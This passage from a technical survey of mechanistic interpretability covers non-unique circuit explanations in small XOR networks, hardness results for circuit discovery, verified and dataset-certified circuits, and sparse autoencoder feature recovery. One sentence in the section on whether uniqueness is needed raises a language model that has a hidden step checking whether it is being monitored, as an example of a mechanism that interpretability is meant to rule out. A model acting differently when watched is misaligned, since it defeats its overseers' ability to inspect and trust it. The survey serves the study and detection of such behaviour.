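2. **Interpretations of a circuit.** Working layer by layer, they looked for a logic gate that each unit might compute. A threshold turns the unit's activation into 0 or 1, and the gate must give that value from the values of the units feeding into it.
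3. **Algorithms.** They listed the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT to a depth of three. There are 56, not counting reorderings.
4. **Locations of an algorithm.** For a given formula, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to sets of units and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%. They counted only minimal ones, to avoid counting variants of the same assignment.

The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from formulas instead, they tested only two of them and found 159 perfect locations, at least one for each. So none of the four things they searched for (circuit, interpretation, formula and location) was unique.

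They count two explanations as incompatible if the two name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is a generous way to count disagreements, as a second XOR network of the same size shows. That network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and they print all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Those 24 use only six different sets of thresholds. The four interpretations that share each set assign every unit the same value on every input, and differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that never occurs. For example, one describes the output unit as "not $a$" and another as "$b$ and not $a$", but in this network $b$ is always true when $a$ is false.

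The six sets of thresholds differ more substantially. The first hidden unit computes NAND (not both inputs on) in three of them and NOR (neither input on) in the other three. The toy network has the same ambiguity. Its unit $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 0.5 makes it OR and one of 1.5 makes it AND. Neither label captures all the information in the unit's value, and which label is better depends on how later units use that value.

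Other duplicates reflect redundancy in the network itself. If a network contains two complete copies of a mechanism, as the three-unit network does, a definition that returned only one would omit a real circuit. The count of 45,543 therefore mixes real redundancy with choices of threshold and differences that no ordinary run could reveal. It shows that the criteria fail to select one explanation, but the 45,543 explanations are not all deeply different accounts of how the network works.

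### Size, number of tasks and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers of $k$ units each. A larger network offers more places to put an explanation, but it might also leave most of its units idle and so have fewer. The counts rose steeply:

| | Median at $k = 2$ | Median at $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Locations of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

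These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true counts are higher, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network and never considered gates spread over several units.

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but beyond about four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that a network trained on more tasks has less capacity for redundant copies of a computation. It also gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, are less ambiguous per task than a perceptron trained only on XOR, though the experiments stop at six gates and can't establish this.

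The details of training mattered less. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on the number of locations for algorithms. Méloux and colleagues conclude that better training might remove some explanations but is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. Listing all its circuits is infeasible, so they searched only the small final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce its output. Each can be combined with the intact first part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits that behave identically on the data.

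In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask why an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more node.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating this as a problem of statistical inference. An explanation becomes a parameter to estimate from recordings of the network, and an interpretability method becomes an estimator. With $Q$ for the distribution over questions about the network, $\mathcal{E}$ for the class of permitted explanations and $D$ for the measure of error, one way to write the target is

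$$E^* \in \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\bigl[D\bigl(q(E),\, q(f)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $q(f)$ is the network's answer to question $q$ and $q(E)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. A question could be "what is the output on this input?" or "what does the output become if this unit is zero?" The problem is identifiable if only one explanation achieves the minimum.

This helps distinguish failures that look alike in practice. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, as in the XOR networks, the problem is non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help. If an explanation changes whenever we draw a new sample of questions, the estimate has high variance, which more data will reduce. An explanation can also fail to generalise, meaning that it is accurate for the questions in $Q$ but wrong for the ones that matter, as when an alignment map fails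 on new names. Fixing this requires a different $Q$. A method can also make a false discovery by finding structure where there is none, as with the perfect scores for random Pythia models. The paper's comparison with randomised networks is meant to catch this. The paper treats non-identifiability as important for understanding the other three failures.

Since a tie is relative to the questions, asking different questions can break it. Suppose an explanation of the toy XOR network on the input (1,1) has to state how much each unit contributes to the output:

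$$y = c_0 + c_1\,[h_1 \text{ intact}] + c_2\,[h_2 \text{ intact}].$$

If an explanation has to match only the normal output, which is 0, any $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ that sum to zero will do. Ablating one unit at a time adds two more equations. Setting $h_2$ to zero gives an output of 2, so $c_0 + c_1 = 2$. Setting $h_1$ to zero gives −2, so $c_0 + c_2 = -2$. The three equations have exactly one solution, $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = -2$. By the same argument, intervening on one component at a time gives a unique solution for any number of components, provided their contributions simply add up.

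A unique explanation can still be wrong. In the three-unit network, ablating any one unit on the input (1,1) leaves the output at 1, so the only explanation of this form that fits has a constant of 1 and contributions of zero. It correctly predicts the result of every single ablation, but it also predicts an output of 1 when we ablate all three units, and the actual output is 0. An explanation of this form cannot express that the units can stand in for each other. Testing ablations of pairs and triples of units would reveal the error, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

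### Whether uniqueness is needed

Researchers commonly write as if there were only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues collect phrases from well-known papers, such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit", and note that none of the papers states uniqueness as an assumption. They suggest that the expectation is partly psychological, because people prefer a single coherent account to several incompatible ones.

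Other sciences sometimes manage without a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it lets people predict or control the network, and it doesn't matter how many other explanations would work as well. In a dispute over alignment search, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a subspace can change a network's output through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that such an explanation still predicts and controls behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of the explanation settles the matter.

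Having several explanations that pass the same tests is acceptable if the purpose is modest. Someone who wants to predict the toy network's output on ordinary inputs can use "OR and not AND" or "exactly one of OR and AND" equally well. But someone who wants to rule out a mechanism needs all the explanations to agree on whether it is present. If one explanation of a language model contains no step that checks whether anyone is monitoring the model, and another that passes the same tests does contain one, the first is no evidence that the step is absent.

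A specification could therefore define the solution as what all successful explanations have in common, rather than as any one of them. This would be safer, but the explanations may have nothing in common, as with the two minimum circuits of the three-unit network.

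## The computational cost of finding circuits

A definition of a circuit doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one. The three-unit network has only 8 subsets of units, so a computer can test them all. A network with 100 units has about $10^{30}$ subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and whether any method can avoid that growth. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) applied the theory to explanations based on a network's inputs, such as the smallest set of input features that fixes the output. Adolfi and colleagues applied it to circuits.

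### Complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the input. Running a network once takes polynomial time. Theorists treat polynomial-time problems as tractable and problems that need exponential time as intractable.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a circuit of at most 20 units reproduces the network's output on a given input is in NP, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so hardness results depend on this assumption or similar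 ones.

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that ask whether something exists that works for all cases. The global version of the circuit question has this form:

$$\exists\, C \;\; \forall x: \; C(x) = M(x),$$

where $C$ is a circuit of limited size, $M$ is the network and $x$ ranges over all possible inputs.

A hard problem can still be manageable if the difficulty comes from a quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity $k$ if some algorithm solves it in $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps, where $n$ is the input's size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any computable function. For example, a network of 1,000 units has about $10^{23}$ circuits of exactly 10 units. That is too many to test one by one, but an algorithm that needed only $2^k \cdot n$ steps would take about a million steps.

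Approximation is another way around a hard problem. Instead of the smallest circuit, one might accept a circuit that is provably not much larger.

### Hardness results for multi-layer perceptrons

Adolfi and colleagues analysed multi-layer perceptrons that use the same kind of units as the toy XOR network and end with a step that turns the output into 0 or 1. The table gives their main results.

| Query | Given inputs (local) | All inputs (global) |
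|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most $u$ units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of at most $u$ units | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Units to ablate, clamp or patch, at most $u$ | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit of at most $u$ units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
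| Robustness to deleting up to $k$ units | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | polynomial time | open |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. For example, a single deletion that changes the output shows that a network isn't robust.

The proof that bounded sufficient circuits are hard to find uses the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a guest list and a record of who knows whom, whether some $k$ guests all know each other. The proof turns any such list and record into a network with an input unit, one unit per guest, one unit per pair of guests who know each other, and an output unit. A pair's unit is on only if the units of both guests are on. The output is 1 only if the number of pair units that are on is at least $k(k-1)/2$, the number of pairs among $k$ guests.

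With no units removed and an input of 1, the network outputs 1 if the list contains enough acquaintances. For $k = 3$, we look for a sufficient circuit of at most 8 units. It must contain the input, the output and at least three acquaintance units, which leaves room for at most three guest units. Three acquaintances among three guests means that they all know each other. So a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

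Every network in this proof has four layers, one input, one output and no connection weight above 1, so the problem stays hard for shallow networks. It also stays hard when the requested circuit is small, because theorists have strong reasons to think that the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable for $k$. Limiting depth and width together makes the search fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the network then has so few units that one can list every subset of them.

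Accepting approximate answers doesn't make these queries tractable in general. For the smallest sufficient, necessary, ablated, clamped or patched set, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of units of the optimum. They also rule out schemes that can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum, and three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally give a wrong answer or run for too long. The results don't cover approximation within a fixed ratio, so they leave open whether, for example, a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

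Counting circuits is intractable too. Méloux and colleagues could count the 85 perfect circuits of their XOR network because the network was tiny. Counting local sufficient circuits of bounded size is complete for #P, a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP and Σ₂ᵖ. So there is probably no efficient general method for counting a network's rival circuits.

### Why covering all inputs is harder

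A local circuit can be checked by running it on the given inputs, but checking a global circuit this way would require running it on every possible input. A network that takes 784 black-or-white pixels, the number in a standard image of a handwritten digit, has about $10^{236}$ possible inputs. A single mismatch with the network refutes the circuit, but no known method can always quickly find a mismatch or show that none exists. A search for a global circuit therefore has to solve a hard problem even to check one candidate.

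The proof for the global version uses logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. For example, "$a$, or not $a$, or both $a$ and $b$" is always true, and remains so with only the terms "$a$" and "not $a$". Deciding whether some $k$ terms of such a formula are enough to keep it always true is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because each selection of terms has to be checked against every assignment of values. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with two units for each term, so that a small global circuit corresponds to a small set of terms that is still always true.

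Researchers could use SAT solvers for local circuit queries, because any NP-complete problem can be efficiently translated into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. SAT is also NP-complete, but after decades of engineering, solvers often work well on real instances. If NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different classes, as theorists expect, the global query has no such efficient translation.

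Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a dataset but fails on other inputs. Such failures would appear even if global searches took little compute, because most researchers test circuits only on a dataset. The complexity result explains why they can't simply switch to the stronger, global test.

### A fast search for quasi-minimal circuits

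A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and comes with one unit whose deletion breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can find such a circuit for a given input by binary search:

1. List the units in any order. Consider the sequence of circuits that begins with the full network and deletes one more unit at each step, until none are left.
2. Label the full network "yes", because it gives the right output, and the empty circuit "no", because it doesn't.
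3. Test the circuit halfway between the "yes" and the "no". If its output is right, it becomes the new "yes". Otherwise it becomes the new "no".
4. Repeat until the "yes" and the "no" are neighbours. The "yes" circuit is sufficient, and the one unit that separates it from the "no" circuit is the breaking point.

Suppose we run this on the three-unit network with the input (1,0) and delete $h_3$, then $h_1$, then $h_2$. The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ outputs 1, as the full network does, while $\{h_2\}$ outputs 0. The search therefore returns $\{h_1, h_2\}$ with $h_1$ as the breaking point. It cannot detect that $h_2$ is superfluous.

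Each test halves the remaining sequence, so a network of a million units needs only about 20 tests. The method works even if the labels switch back and forth along the sequence, because somewhere between a "yes" and a later "no", a "yes" is immediately followed by a "no". The method needs an input on which deleting everything changes the output. This rules out (0,0), for example, because the empty circuit and the three-unit network both output 0 on it.

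This method is fast but gives only a weak guarantee, because the entire network counts as a quasi-minimal circuit if any single unit is essential. Deleting units that seem unimportant first tends to give smaller circuits, but doesn't guarantee how small they will be.

### What greedy pruning finds

ACDC, a widely used algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues point out that it runs in polynomial time and so is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, such as finding minimal sufficient circuits. They argue that it is in effect suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. In their view, this explains why it sometimes produces interesting results but also returns circuits that contain unnecessary parts, fail on other inputs, or vary a lot with its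 settings.

The argument from running time has a gap because the hardness results for minimal circuits apply to problems that limit the circuit's size, and ACDC has no such limit. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal circuit when the circuit's size is not limited is still open, as the table shows.

An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, supports the conclusion more directly. A network has two inputs and six units:

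$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six units. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel out, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the network outputs $x_2$. The smallest sufficient circuit is $\{v_1\}$.

Greedy pruning doesn't find this circuit. It can remove $v_6$, but removing any one of the other five units changes the output on some input. The search therefore stops at $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ regardless of the order in which it tries the units, although four of these five are unnecessary. Discovering this requires removing both units of a cancelling pair at once. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. This condition is stronger than quasi-minimality but weaker than minimality.

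For a network with $n$ components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about $\log n$ tests. Greedy pruning, repeated until no single component can be removed, finds a locally minimal circuit with at most about $n^2$ tests. If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail, a single greedy pass of $n$ tests finds a truly minimal circuit. This is because a component that can't be removed at one step can't be removed later, when the circuit is smaller. The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, because $\{v_1\}$ passes and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails.

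### Whether the results apply to trained transformers

Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues say that their results bear on the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers. The results are less informative about searches over attention heads, which usually treat a whole perceptron as one component. Some of the proofs also require a circuit to match an output of 0 or 1 exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a small difference in a continuous score. Adolfi and colleagues leave such tolerance for future work.

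A more basic objection is that these are worst-case results. They show that any fast algorithm must fail on some networks, but the networks in the proofs encode puzzles about guest lists, and training would not produce them. SAT solvers succeed on many practical problems because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack, and trained networks could also have helpful structure. For example, if a network contains many redundant circuits, a heuristic is more likely to find one, though that circuit is then not the only explanation.

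Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that little is known about the structure of trained networks, so it makes sense to ask first which problems can be solved without assuming any structure. They also say the available evidence suggests that trained networks lack helpful structure, because heuristics have often returned circuits that are unfaithful or too large.

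That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a search can return a poor circuit for reasons other than computational hardness. The network may not contain a small faithful circuit, or the researchers may have scored the search on a different problem, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr example. Under the usual assumptions, the hardness results do rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every perceptron. How often trained networks resemble the hard cases is still an open empirical question.

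### Circuits verified over a region of inputs

One way to get a guarantee is to accept a much longer computation on a smaller problem. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given one by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. This lies between the local and the global query. For a region $\mathcal{Z}$ and a tolerance $\delta$, a circuit $C$ is input-robust if

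$$\lVert C(z) - M(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

with everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen values.

The toy XOR network shows how this differs from testing individual inputs. The circuit $h_1$, with $h_2$ set to zero, gives the same output as the full network on (1,0). But if each input can vary by 0.1, $x_1 + x_2$ can reach 1.2. At that point, $h_2$ is 0.2 in the full network, and the two outputs differ by 0.4. The circuit is therefore input-robust in this region only if $\delta$ is at least 0.4.

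Hadad and colleagues check the condition with a neural-network verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces one. Because the verifier takes only one network, they join the original network and a copy of the circuit at the input layer. An output is unacceptable if the two halves' outputs differ by more than $\delta$. A greedy search then removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit.

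They tested the method on small image-recognition networks from the verification literature. The components were individual neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet. They compared it with the same greedy search using sampled inputs instead of a verifier. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

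| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust | Verifier: time | Verifier: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't certify. It is more informative that most of the sampled circuits fail and that the verified ones are only slightly larger. The verified search takes roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, on networks far smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

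The same approach addresses the arbitrary choice of replacement values. A circuit is patching-robust if it matches the network on the given inputs when the removed components are set to the values they produce together on any input in a region. To check this, the verifier runs the full network on one input and the circuit on another, and copies the missing activations from the first run into the second. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition. The verified circuits were about the same size, and finding one took from 3 minutes for TaxiNet to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10. The result no longer depends on a single replacement value, but someone still has to choose the region.

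Requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotonic if two conditions hold, and a single greedy pass then finds a minimal circuit. The first condition is that the region for patching contains the region for inputs. The second is that any mixture of component activations from two inputs also occurs on some input in the region. The toy XOR network violates the second condition, because $h_1$ can be 0 and $h_2$ can be 1, but never on the same input. In a deep network, where later activations depend on earlier ones, the condition seems unlikely to hold exactly.

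When the test is monotonic, Hadad and colleagues can also bound the size of the smallest circuit. They look for blocking sets, also called necessary circuits, which are sets that share at least one component with every faithful circuit. In the three-unit network, $\{h_1, h_3\}$ is a blocking set. The smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a minimum circuit. Listing all the blocking sets is infeasible for a larger network, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the minimum circuit's size. The experiments looked only for blocking sets of up to three components, and some greedy circuits matched the resulting bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed the test if the monotonicity condition held.

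### Circuits certified against changes to the dataset

Circuit searches depend on a dataset of examples that show the behaviour, and changing a few examples can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a guarantee against such changes. They measure a change by its edit distance, the number of examples that someone adds, removes or replaces. Their method works with any search algorithm whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

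1. Create many random versions of the dataset by deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on each version and record which components it includes.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the versions, and exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than a share $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.
4. Build the circuit from the included components only.

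The experiments use 1,000 random versions and a statistical correction, so that the decisions hold with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

If someone replaces one example, the original and edited datasets give the same random version whenever the deletion step removes that example, which happens with probability $p$. For $r$ edits, the probability is $p^r$. The share of versions in which the search selects a component can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. A component whose share starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 1/2$. Solving this inequality for $r$ gives the formula.

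This argument shows that the majority decision for a component can't flip. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit also remains unchanged, but their proof doesn't establish this stronger result. With $p = 0.6$, one edit could reduce a component's share from 96% to 56%. The majority would still favour including it, but with $\tau = 0.95$ the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit.

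The method handles much larger models than verification does. Anani and colleagues apply it to 3,840 channels in the image classifier ResNet-101, 9,216 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. For one image class in ResNet-101, a single search took 1.0 seconds and the certified version 2.4 seconds. Certification adds little time because the search scores each image separately, and the scores can be reused across versions. Without this reuse, certification would have taken about 1,000 seconds. A search like ACDC, whose later steps depend on what it removed earlier, would probably need something closer to the full computation.

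The table compares certified circuits with circuits found by the same search without certification. Each figure is the best accuracy over a range of circuit sizes, with the share of components at that size in brackets.

| Model and test data | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
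| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify. Anani and colleagues take the certified circuits' high accuracy on these photographs as a sign that the circuits capture the concept rather than misleading cues. In support, they show that the components on which the method abstains often respond to things that accompany the object, such as wrists in pictures of digital watches.

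However, the experiments test each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "African crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. High accuracy also doesn't show that a circuit is faithful to the full network. On ImageNet-A, the network classifies about 7% of the pictures correctly and the circuits about 94%, so they must disagree on at least about 87%. The GPT-2 circuits do agree with the network, because both choose the right next word every time.

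The number of edits the guarantee covers also varies greatly. For the image circuits, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$ give $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images in a class. For the language tasks, $r$ ranges from 8 to 59 with datasets of 100 prompts. The largest values require $p = 0.99$, which leaves an average of one prompt in each random version of the dataset. The certified components are then those that the search selects almost regardless of which prompt it is given.

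This kind of certificate is about the stability of the search, whereas a verifier checks that the circuit agrees with the network. A search that ignored its dataset and always returned $h_2$ from the three-unit network would be stable, but the circuit it returned would be wrong.

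## Feature identification as a recovery problem

A circuit search starts from a list of parts, and the choice of parts depends on assumptions about how the network works. Attention heads and single units are easy to list, but a single unit often mixes several features, so researchers would rather use the features themselves. They have to define what a feature is before they can search for one.

### Four definitions of a feature

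The most common definition treats a feature as a human concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe features as "interpretable properties of the input computed by the model". Because this definition depends on what people find interpretable, it gives no way to tell when a list of features is complete, but researchers can use it to test whether a given part of the network tracks a given concept. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 highly active latents (entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary) from the small language model Pythia-70M for a link with the sentiment of film reviews. The test compares each latent with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other latents but no link to the labels. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 latents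 passed. The paper calls the other 75% "noise or spurious correlations", but a latent unrelated to sentiment could still be a feature for something else, such as the past tense.

Under a second definition, a feature is a direction in activation space. This definition alone excludes nothing, since every vector has a direction. Under a third, a feature is a variable that the network's later computation uses, which is the idea behind intervention algebras. The gnostic neuron $h_2$ in the three-unit network is a feature under the first definition but not the third, because the output never depends on it.

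The fourth definition assumes that a generative model produces the activations by combining unknown directions in different amounts on different inputs. The features are the units of that model. Only this definition makes identifying features a recovery problem, which has a hidden right answer that a method either finds or doesn't.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes six claims people make about a feature: (1) the activations carry information about it; (2) a stated kind of decoder can read its value; (3) its direction has been identified; (4) replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway; and (6) the explanation predicts the results of new interventions. Recovery is the third claim, and a method can succeed at it without showing whether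 the network uses the feature.

### How many features a layer can hold

The linear representation hypothesis supplies the generative model. It holds that a layer's activations $x$ are a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m = Df,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input, and the matrix $D$ has the directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ as its columns. If the layer has $n$ dimensions and $m$ is greater than $n$, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition is the representation of more features than dimensions by means of such overlapping directions. A unit that responds to several things isn't proof of superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the units' axes has the same effect.

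Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility says that each feature also has a probe, a vector $b_i$ with

$$|\,b_i \cdot x - f_i\,| < \varepsilon.$$

The probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ also picks up every other active feature $j$ in proportion to $b_i \cdot d_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. This is called interference. Feature directions can overlap heavily without causing it. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ are only 37° apart, but the probes $(1, -4/3)$ and $(0, 5/3)$ recover both features exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

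Suppose at most $k$ features are active at once. If any method of reading the features is allowed, a layer of width on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough, which is a classical result from compressed sensing. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a width on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary. The first of these bounds is easy to see. If the feature values are at most 1 and all dot products between different directions are below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features cause a total interference below $\varepsilon$. Random directions in a wide enough layer meet this condition.

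In both cases, the number of linearly represented features can grow exponentially with the width. The width limits the number of features active at the same time, $k$, more tightly. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the required width in the classical result and nearly quadruples it for linear probes.

These widths guarantee accuracy on every allowed combination of features. If only average accuracy matters, a simple non-linear readout can do much better than a linear one. Shi and colleagues' survey gives an example in which two features are stored in one dimension as $x = f_1 - f_2$, where each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Reading them as $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ fails only when both are on. At $p = 0.01$, this readout explains 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas the best linear readout explains 50% for any $p$. A feature may therefore be present even when a linear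 probe fails to recover it.

### The recovery problem and its usual method

The problem can now be stated without mentioning any method.

- **Given:** samples of activations $x = Df$, where $D$ is an unknown $n \times m$ matrix with $m > n$, and $f$ is an unknown non-negative vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries, which differs from sample to sample.
- **Return:** the columns of $D$, in any order and at any positive scale.
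- **Correct if:** every true direction appears in the answer, and nothing else does.

The specification must leave the order and scale of the columns open because no data could determine them. For example, doubling a column and halving its coefficient leaves $x$ unchanged. Sparsity makes it possible for the answer to be unique apart from order and scale. Without it, one could write every activation as a combination of the coordinate axes, and the axes would be as good an answer as any other.

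A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual method, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Its encoder $g(x) = \max(0, Wx + b)$ turns the activations into a long list of latent values, and its decoder $\hat{D}$ turns these back into activations. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lVert x - \hat{D}\,g(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert g(x)\rVert_1\,\bigr].$$

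The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds up the latent values and so favours codes with few active latents. The decoder's columns need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent values.

This objective does not include the true matrix $D$. A low loss means that $\hat{D}$ allows accurate and sparse reconstruction, but other dictionaries may do this as well as $D$ or better. Common evaluations have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several of these evaluations.

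### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows how a wrong dictionary can win. Put three features in two dimensions, with unit directions at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (0, 1), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right).$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is −1/2. We assume each feature is either 0 or 1 and read its value by taking the dot product of $x$ with its direction.

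If only feature 1 is active, then $x = d_1$ and the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives (1, 0, 0), which is correct. The same works for the other two features, so three features fit in two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time.

If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative readout to zero gives the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). The nonzero entries correspond to the right features but are half their true size, so the reconstruction is half as long as $x$.

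The sum $d_1 + d_2$ also equals $-d_3$, a unit vector. A dictionary that contains $-d_3$ can therefore code the pair with one active latent of size 1, whereas the true features need two active latents whose sizes sum to 2. Adding $-d_1$ and $-d_2$ for the other pairs gives a dictionary of six directions. With the encoder $2\max(0, u \cdot x - \tfrac12)$ for each direction $u$, this dictionary reconstructs each feature alone and each pair exactly, always with one active latent. If single features and pairs are equally common, the true dictionary needs 1.5 active latents on average, so the six-direction dictionary scores better on the SAE objective.

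Nor is this just the right answer with three extras. The latent for $d_1$ now stays off when features 1 and 2 are active together, so it means "feature 1 alone" and no longer "feature 1". (Whether a longer dictionary is worth its shorter codes is the question behind description-length SAEs.)

Limiting the dictionary to three latents doesn't necessarily help. If every input had exactly two active features, the dictionary $\{-d_1, -d_2, -d_3\}$ would reconstruct each input perfectly with one latent. This dictionary contains none of the true directions, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

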